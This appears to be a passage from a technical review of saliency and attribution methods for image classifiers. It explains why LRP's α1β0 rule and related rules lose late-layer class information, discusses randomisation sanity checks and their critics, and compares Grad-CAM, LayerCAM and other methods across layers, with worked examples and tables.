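Given these objections, we can no longer claim that α1β0 maps follow from Taylor's theorem. The maps may still be right, but the evidence for α1β0, and for composites that contain it, has to come from testing the maps themselves.

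## How backward rules lose the information of late layers

LRP's α1β0 rule keeps scores from growing by passing on only positive contributions. In a deep network, this restriction can make the attribution map nearly independent of the late layers, even though those layers decide between the classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) derived this effect in *When Explanations Lie* from a property of non-negative matrices and found it in most of the modified backward rules they tested.

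### Why positive contributions lead to a fixed pattern

The derivation has four steps:

1. For a given image, the forward pass fixes the fraction of each unit's relevance that goes to each of its inputs. These fractions form a matrix Zₖ for layer k, and the pixel scores are Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v, where v is the signal that selects the class.
2. Under α1β0, every fraction is zero or positive.
3. Each column of Z₁ · Z₂ is therefore a mixture of Z₁'s columns with non-negative weights. Such a mixture always points somewhere between the vectors it combines, so the range of directions cannot widen as more layers join the product.
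4. Under certain conditions, the range shrinks to a single direction c. Every column of the product is then a multiple of c, which means that the matrix has rank one. Multiplying it by any v gives c times a number.

Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input, so the early layers determine the pattern c. The late layers change only the number that multiplies c, and scaling the heatmap removes that number.

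For example, suppose every layer has the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The signal starts as (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 10 | (29,525, 29,524) | (29,524, 29,525) | 0.9999999994 |

Both signals have the same (1, 1) component and differ only in the sign of their (1, −1) component. The matrix triples the (1, 1) component and leaves the (1, −1) component unchanged. After ten layers, the ratio of the (1, −1) component to the (1, 1) component has shrunk by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, to about 17 millionths.

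α1β0 also divides each column by its sum, which is 3 here. If the output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 0.500008 and 0.499992 for class A, and the reverse for class B. The total is still exactly 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the loss.

The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only when the two units have no positively contributing input in common. The assumption rules out a limit such as the identity matrix, which sends each unit's relevance to a different input.

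A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how close the product of its matrices comes to rank one. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each filter as covering a single position. The columns of the product converged exponentially fast and were the same to within floating-point precision after seven layers.

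Convolutions slow this down because units at distant positions share no inputs. With 1 × 1 filters, signals converge only within each position. Overlapping 3 × 3 filters also mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers do. The feature maps in the last stage of ResNet-50 are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix the whole image.

Negative entries can prevent convergence, but they don't always. The matrix [[2, −1], [1, 2]] rotates and lengthens every signal, so the signals for classes A and B stay at right angles at any depth. The matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] triples (1, −1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so both signals approach the same pattern with opposite signs.

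### Measuring convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect with cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both backward by the same rule and computed their cosine similarity at each earlier layer. In convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position. A similarity near 1 means the rule has erased nearly all the difference between the two vectors.

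The experiment used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 images per network and five random vectors per image. The table summarises the results for the two large networks. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by an estimate of the input pattern that the unit detects.

| Method | Backward step | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Positive and negative contributions | None |
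| LRP-αβ, α1β0 | Positive contributions only | Among the fastest |
| LRP-αβ, α2β1 | Both, with positive ones weighted more | At least 0.99 |
| LRP-αβ, α5β4 | Both, with more similar weights | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Both | At least 0.99, but slower |
| Guided backpropagation, RectGrad | Negative signals blocked | At least 0.99 |
| DeepLIFT | Both, with positive and negative signals mixed | None |

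Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for α1β0 was within one millionth of 1. The theorem covers only the non-negative rules, so the evidence for α2β1 and PatternAttribution is experimental. For PatternAttribution, it comes from a single set of estimated patterns. α5β4 reduces convergence on VGG-16 but also makes the maps noisier.

DeepLIFT avoids this loss because it lets positive and negative signals affect each other. The positive signal it passes down combines positive weights times the positive signal from above with negative weights times the negative signal. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, each signal passed through its own chain of matrices. Both chains should converge because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative, and the modified method was among the fastest to converge.

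A second test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one VGG-16 image, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and their absolute differences summed to only 0.000371.

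A third test replaced VGG-16's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output. For the converging methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an α1β0 map, because the logit could become negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore calculated SSIM for both each map and its inverted version, and used the higher value.

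The composite of LRP rules avoids part of the problem. On VGG-16, it applies LRP-0 to the three fully connected layers, which preserves class differences, so convergence begins only in the convolutional layers. The choice of class can therefore change which areas of the map are bright, but not the details within each area. This agrees with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that composites highlight different areas for a cat and a dog. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite's signals still converged across the whole image.

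### Sharp maps that don't distinguish classes

A map whose pattern comes from early layers follows the edges and textures they detect. It can look sharp and plausible while containing almost no information about why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because the usual test images show objects of only one class, so a map that highlights the most prominent object usually looks right. They also note that a map's insensitivity to late layers may matter little when local features are enough evidence, as in some brain scans.

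In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp had already observed the problem in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Using α1β0 in every layer except the first, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten randomly selected classes. The four maps were almost identical. In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the VGG-16 maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

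Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLUs and max-pooling, which determine which units can receive relevance, whatever the class. This explains why the maps have zeros in the same places, but not why their nonzero values have the same pattern. LRP-0 passes through the same ReLUs and pooling layers without converging, so Sixt and colleagues' explanation is more convincing.

Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the alternatives from the map for the chosen class:

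contrastive map = max(0, R − R′)

Here R is the ordinary map. To get R′, Gu and colleagues either spread the chosen class's score evenly over all other classes or reverse the signs of the weights leading to the chosen class. Conservation gives both maps the same total, so subtracting one from the other cancels what they have in common. In the matrix example, the scores after three layers are (0.519, 0.481) for class A and (0.481, 0.519) for class B. Subtracting B's scores from A's and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.037, 0), which highlights only the first input.

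On the images with zebras and elephants, the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal that matched the chosen class. However, subtraction cannot restore information that convergence has erased. After ten layers in the example, the scores differ by only 0.000017, and in half precision both round to 0.5, so their difference becomes zero. Sixt and colleagues therefore conclude that contrastive LRP doesn't resolve the underlying problem. The method can still be useful in networks where enough of the difference survives.

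Gu and colleagues also tested how well each method finds an important part of the image. In each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average colours and measured how much the activation for the correct class fell. A larger fall is better.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
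| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

On VGG-16, contrastive LRP was only slightly better than LRP, and guided backpropagation, which is insensitive to the late layers, performed best. This test uses only the correct class, so it cannot detect whether a map is insensitive to the class. When an image has one main object, a map that highlights that object for every class can still score well.

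### Randomising the network's parameters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test that Sixt and colleagues later used. If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the map. Cascading randomisation randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output towards the input. Independent randomisation randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

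They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet, dividing it into 17 blocks, and smaller networks on images of digits and clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when layers were given random weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, did not change however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues later found that part of this result was wrong, because a bug had kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised. Their corrected maps were still insensitive to the late layers.

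For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation between pixel rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. The bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the attributions after they had randomised several blocks.

Multiplying the gradients by the input explains this. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Gradients of (5, 2, −3) give scores of (0, 1.8, −0.3), and gradients of (−4, −3, 2) give (0, −2.7, 0.2). The absolute scores rank the pixels in the same order, although the signed scores rank them in opposite orders. The image's structure can therefore appear in the scores even when the gradients are unrelated.

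Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, even though the network had learned no meaningful relation between digits and labels. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A plausible outline in a map is therefore poor evidence that the map explains the classifier.

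### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests rank attribution methods differently from tests of faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they blurred parts of images in the order given by each attribution map, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although they did worse under randomisation.

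Their first explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two independent noise maps have an expected covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew new random scores each time would therefore pass the test easily. Gradient maps may likewise pass partly because shattering makes them noisy.

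Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after randomisation:

- If the unchanged early layers don't respond to part of the image, such as a smooth lake surface, no later layer can respond to it either.
- Skip connections carry activations around a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised one convolution in the last stage of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones.
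- Units with large activations usually continue to contribute most. With two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights is at most about 3%.

They conclude that the test can show whether parameters affect a map at all but should not be used to rank methods. They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing a network's parameters enough to alter its predictions should also alter the explanation.

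In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object instead that the results depend on the images and the task. They combined two objects in each image and trained separate networks to classify one or the other. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label. This shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on training, but not that they depend on the late layers, because separately trained networks may also differ in their early layers.

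### Which conclusions survive

The objections undermine rankings based on SSIM after randomisation, but not the theorem or the CSC measurements. CSC and the comparison between classes both use the unchanged trained network, so the effect of randomisation on activations cannot confound them. Maps for two classes may legitimately be similar if the classes depend on many of the same features, but this would not explain why the α1β0 maps for a cat and a spaniel were practically identical.

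The success of LRP and guided backpropagation in the covering test doesn't contradict this either, because that test, like Gu and colleagues' patch test, doesn't compare maps for different classes.

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it can be close to 1 even when two maps rank their scores differently. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) evaluates a transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, yet the correlation between their rankings was negative. The highest-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. In the matrix example, the scores after three layers have a similarity of 0.997 although their rankings are opposite. A CSC of 0.99 can therefore leave differences that contrastive LRP can recover, whereas a value within a millionth of 1 leaves much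 less to recover.

Other recent work keeps the randomisation test but interprets it more cautiously. *Playing the Network Backward* replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions, citing Binder and colleagues. It reports results after randomising every layer, which cannot isolate the influence of the late ones. Sarpong and Commey treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows a VGG-16 map of a sea lion losing the object's structure before low-level edges as randomisation moves towards the input. A map that depends on both early and late layers should change this way, but this is only one example.

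*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives a clearer example of insensitivity. After VGG-16's last three layers were randomised, its SplitLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a similarity in edge directions of about 0.99. SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the maps would have appeared to change considerably if judged by SSIM alone.

In a later study of averaged LRP maps, Binder and colleagues instead attribute LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation to limits on the size of LRP-αβ scores, which hold for weights of any size. But convergence to rank one explains why the pattern stays the same, which limits on size do not.

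The α1β0 rule is still used to compare classes. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) uses it in every layer except the first to calculate the relevance of pixels to a chosen label. One can easily check whether such scores depend on the label by computing maps for two labels on the same image and comparing both their values and their rankings.

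## Choosing the layer to which the output is attributed

A backward pass can stop at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It scores the activations there, and the program then enlarges this small map to the size of the image. Explosion, shattering and linearisation error have fewer layers in which to build up. However, the map is coarser, and it is correct only if each activation describes the part of the image at the same position.

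### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped at the last convolutional layer. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and S for the logit. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, the average of its gradients:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

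map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

For VGG-16, the result is a 14 × 14 map, which the program enlarges by interpolation. The final ReLU removes negative values, which tend to belong to other objects in the image. Without it, the method placed its box wrongly in 74.98% of ImageNet images instead of 59.65%.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Its units respond to class-specific patterns, and it keeps spatial information, which the fully connected layers discard. In their main comparison on VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.51% of images, compared with 61.12% for boxes from gradient maps. Both figures include the 30.38% of images that the network misclassified, which count as errors whatever the map looks like. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the layer's coarse grid is why their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles.

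Grad-CAM located objects progressively worse at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but sharply where the resolution changes, and in the earlier stages they no longer picked out the chosen animal. This evidence is visual, but Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021) measured the decline on VGG-19 in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*. Their removal test masks pixels from the lowest score to the highest and records accuracy as it goes, so a higher value is better. The other columns compare the map with the object's outline on ImageNet and Pascal VOC images.

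| Layer used by Grad-CAM | Removal test | Pixels labelled correctly, ImageNet | Pixels labelled correctly, VOC | Average precision, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 37.8 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| 4 layers shallower | 29.9 | 65.5 | 18.4 | 44.5 |
| 8 layers shallower | 16.0 | 50.5 | 17.2 | 43.4 |

The removal test shows a clear decline, but average precision on VOC rose slightly. The share of correctly labelled pixels depends on the threshold used to separate object from background in the map. Gur and colleagues set it at the map's mean, so part of the drop from 52.6% to 18.4% may come from that choice.

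### Why averaging over positions fails early

Suppose a channel has four positions, with gradients of +3, −3, +2 and −2. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight, however much it contributes. The table also includes LayerCAM, a later method that does not average the gradients.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
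| Gradient | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 12 | −3 | 4 | −2 | 11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

In general, a channel's gradient times activation sums to

Z × (mean gradient × mean activation + covariance of gradient and activation)

Grad-CAM keeps the first term and drops the second. In the example, the covariance is 11/4 = 2.75, and multiplying it by four gives the entire contribution of 11.

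The covariance is zero when the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. This happens at the end of ResNet-50 because the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and then takes a weighted sum. Grad-CAM then equals gradient times activation, summed over channels, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so gradients can differ between positions even at the last convolution.

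The gradients at different positions in a channel differ far more in early layers. A channel for vertical edges responds to a cat's leg and to the fence behind it, and one edge may raise the score for "cat" while the other lowers it. Averaging the gradients over positions gives both edges the same weight. If that weight is positive, the map shows every vertical edge in the image, whatever the class.

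### LayerCAM and the fusion of layers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, avoid the averaging. Each position of each channel gets its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) × Aₖ(i, j))

In the example, LayerCAM finds the two positions that raise the logit, but it credits the channel with 16 instead of 11 because it drops the negative scores. Cui and Fan measured this excess and found that it grows towards the input, so a LayerCAM map at an early layer shows much evidence that is cancelled by other activations at the same layer.

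LayerCAM gives usable maps at several layers, so Jiang and colleagues combine them. Late maps show roughly where the object is, and early maps add detail. Adding the raw maps would not work well, because the same relevance is spread over more positions in early layers. With Cui and Fan's averages for VGG and an assumed logit of 20, the LayerCAM scores sum to about 308 at the end of stage 1 and 37 at the end of stage 5. Stage 1 has 256 times as many positions, so its average score per position is about 30 times smaller. Without rescaling, the early maps would be nearly invisible in the sum, and the choice of scale determines how much each layer counts.

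Jiang and colleagues report that their maps located and outlined objects more effectively than those of earlier methods. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies shallow and deep feature maps instead of adding them. A shallow value of 0.9 at an edge becomes 0.72 if the deep value there is 0.8, but only 0.045 if it is 0.05, so edges in the background disappear. The system located objects correctly in 67.15% of ImageNet images, counting the top five guesses, 2.13 points better than the previous best. This result also depends on a segmentation network trained on the initial maps, so it is a poor measure of the maps themselves.

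Both results concern finding objects, and a sharp outline can improve such a score even if the logit doesn't depend on it. Selvaraju and colleagues checked how well Grad-CAM and the more detailed Guided Grad-CAM agreed with the fall in the class score when they covered patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, so the added detail hardly improved the agreement, though patches may be too coarse to test that detail.

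### Attribution-guided factorisation

Gur and colleagues carry class information all the way down to the early layers by updating the map at every layer. Their method combines relevance propagation with gradients:

1. Pass relevance down one layer in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions.
2. Pass it down a second time with all activations set to 1, so that only the weights count. This keeps strong edges from attracting relevance merely because they are strong.
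3. Split the positions into foreground and background by the sign of the relevance from step 1, and average the activations in each group to get two typical patterns. Express every position as a mixture of the two and subtract the background's share from the foreground's. Do the same with the gradients.
4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3, together with gradient times activation, to the relevance. Then subtract a constant from the nonzero scores to restore the total.

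As a simplified example, suppose the foreground pattern is (4, 0) and the background pattern is (0, 2). A position with activations (3, 1) contains 0.75 of the foreground pattern and 0.5 of the background pattern, so it scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

Step 1 uses only non-negative fractions. Sixt and colleagues found that rules of this kind converge to the same pattern for every class, but the gradients added at each layer can make the map depend on the class again. On VGG-19, the method gave a different map for each object in photographs with two objects.

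On the removal test, the full method scored 38.9, compared with 37.8 for Grad-CAM. Step 1 alone scored 38.2, so the factorisation and the other additions contributed little to this result. The advantage over Grad-CAM was much larger in outlining objects, where the method got 79.9% of pixels correct on ImageNet, compared with 66.5%.

Gur and colleagues also showed the method's components at convolutional layers 11, 5 and 1 when explaining "cat" for a photograph of a dog and a cat. Semantic content was clearest in the deep maps, and the additions from step 4 looked more like texture in layers closer to the input. The component computed from activations also highlighted the dog. This is a single image, but the change across layers matches what units at these depths respond to. Gur and colleagues say the final maps keep their semantic content and become finer.

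### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers, while Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, so comparing them directly mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) separates these effects by applying every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

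They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so an even spread scores 0.25. They computed 2,000 attributions per method in each of three settings:

- In the ordinary setting, the network processes the whole grid, and all four photographs show different classes.
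- In the disconnected setting, each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own classifier. The other three cannot influence its logit, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. Two opposite corners show the same class.
- In the partly disconnected setting, each photograph has its own classifier, but receptive fields can reach across the borders.

On the ordinary grid, the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored close to an even spread of attribution at the input. At the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients matched Grad-CAM, which did very badly at the input, with a median below 0.25. The choice of layer therefore explains essentially the whole gap between these three methods. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation, however, still gave noisy maps at the last layer of VGG-11.

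Part of this agreement follows from algebra. ResNet-18, like ResNet-50, only averages and takes a weighted sum after its last convolution. When the remaining layers are linear like this, gradient times activation, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline and Grad-CAM all give the same map once the channels are summed, and the plain gradient is the same at every position. VGG-11 has fully connected layers with ReLUs after its last convolution, so the agreement there is an empirical finding.

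In the disconnected setting, Grad-CAM made an error that choosing a late layer does not fix. It highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the logit. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 in both photographs, with gradients of 2 and 0. Gradient times activation gives 10 and 0, but Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, 1, and gives 5 for both. The gradient-based methods that don't average gradients were nearly perfect in this setting at every layer.

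Rao and colleagues then asked whether attribution maps at the input could match those from late layers if the input maps were blurred. Suppose the pixels in two photographs score 5, −3, 4, −4 and 5, −4, 3, −5. The first photograph has 9 of the 17 units of positive attribution, or 53%. If the scores in each photograph are summed first, the totals are 2 and −1, so the first has all the positive attribution. Blurring has this effect gradually, by letting neighbouring scores of opposite sign cancel.

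The table shows the rank correlation across images between the scores of blurred input maps and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blur widths are in pixels, on a 448 × 448 grid.

| Method at the input | Network | No blur | Width 33 | Width 65 | Width 129 | Width 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG-11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
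| Gradient times input | VGG-11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

On VGG-11, Integrated Gradients at the input with the widest blur located the photographs better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Late maps may therefore seem better on this network largely because they add up scores over a region. However, the grid suits a wide blur because each photograph fills a quarter of it. The same blur would smear a small object in a single photograph into its surroundings. The correlations compare one score per image, so a high value means that two methods succeed and fail on the same images, but their maps may still differ.

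Blurring barely improved gradient times input on ResNet-18, or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues explain that normalisation centres the activations around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions almost arbitrary and moves much of the evidence into the biases. This fits the earlier finding that the bias terms from batch normalisation are often large.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), a longer version of the work, covered seven networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM did poorly except near the end of the network. A composite of LRP rules, with α1β0 in most convolutional layers, scored highly at every layer. An attribution map at the input can therefore locate the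 right photograph without blurring.

That LRP result seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that such a composite loses late-layer information across the whole image on ResNet-50. The grid is twice as wide as a normal input, so the signals need more layers to mix, which may explain some of the difference. Rao and colleagues also point out that the score counts only positive attribution, which favours a rule that passes on positive contributions. They found that LRP's result depended strongly on the choice of rules and their settings.

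### Does an activation describe the image beneath it?

Enlarging a late map assumes that the activation at each position depends on the same place in the image, but convolution doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a row of five pixels has values 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and a filter with weights (0, 0, 1) copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, the output is 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. If the logit is the sum of these outputs, a map at this layer highlights the third position, but erasing the third pixel doesn't change the logit.

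Even without such a shift, the enlarged map looks more precise than it is. A unit in a late layer can depend on a region many times wider than its cell of the map, so a cell on a boat might be bright because of the water around it.

Late positions in these networks roughly describe the image beneath them because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence and skip connections copy activations to the same position in the next block. The partly disconnected grid can be used to test this, since each classifier reads only the positions above its own photograph, but those units may draw on the neighbouring photographs. When Rao and colleagues traced the attributions back to the input, the only area outside the photograph that received any was a narrow border around it. On these convolutional networks, the late positions therefore matched the image beneath them to within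 that border, though the test can't detect shifts inside a photograph.

Transformers give less reason to assume that each position in a hidden layer still represents the same part of the input, because attention can move information between any two positions in a single layer. *SkipPLUS* (2024), a workshop paper, recommends skipping the first few layers when explaining vision transformers. This would remove scores dominated by edges and texture, but if attention has already moved information in those layers, the remaining scores may be assigned to the wrong patches of the image.

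### Which layer gives the right map?

Selvaraju and colleagues give better localisation as a reason to prefer late layers. Cui and Fan disagree. They treat any layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network and argue that an attribution to them is valid if it accounts for the output. They think early maps look worse because the network has not finished extracting features by then.

They also reject an explanation they attribute to LayerCAM, that maps differ partly because layers have different resolutions. In the object detector DETR, the ResNet features and the encoder's output have the same resolution, yet the encoder's maps matched the objects better, so resolution cannot be the only cause. Rao and colleagues' blurring experiment suggests that it is still a substantial cause in VGG-11.

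Cui and Fan are inconsistent about this. They write that layers differ in their degree of extraction and not in quality, but they also say that a map needs deep features to reflect the network's complete extraction of semantic content. They therefore criticise another method for stopping at DETR's ResNet features. The best reading of their claim is that every layer can give a correct account, but only late layers give one in terms of fully extracted features.

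A network that relies on background texture is a difficult case for both views. Suppose it recognises boats by the ripples on the water. An image has four positions, one showing the boat and three showing water. An early channel detects edges, with activations of 5 on the boat and 8, 9 and 8 on the water. A late channel outputs only the excess over 5, so its activations are 0, 3, 4 and 3. The logit is their sum, 10, and erasing the boat doesn't change it.

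| Map | Boat | Water | Water | Water | Share on the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, late layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients, early layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0% |
| Grad-CAM, early layer | 3.75 | 6 | 6.75 | 6 | 17% |
| Equal scores | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25% |

Scoring the maps by their overlap with the boat ranks the uninformative map above the three correct ones. Localisation therefore cannot justify the choice of a layer unless one already knows that the network uses the object. Late layers are also no more likely than early ones to highlight the boat here, because even the fully computed feature is a texture.

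The example supports Cui and Fan's claim that a correct attribution is possible at either layer. Their criterion, the error in the sum, rules out early Grad-CAM, whose scores sum to 22.5, but not the equal scores. Erasing the boat shows that the equal scores are wrong. Cui and Fan's objection to removal tests doesn't apply here, because the parts of this image don't interact.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a network that relied on the wrong cue. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images per class, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps from a late layer highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the class sizes the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, and the maps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes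 instead.

If the first set of maps had been scored by overlap with coats and stethoscopes, they would have counted as failures, although they exposed the problem. The improvement after rebalancing confirms that the training images were biased, but it is only indirect evidence that the maps were right. Covering the faces and measuring the change in the logit would have tested the maps directly.
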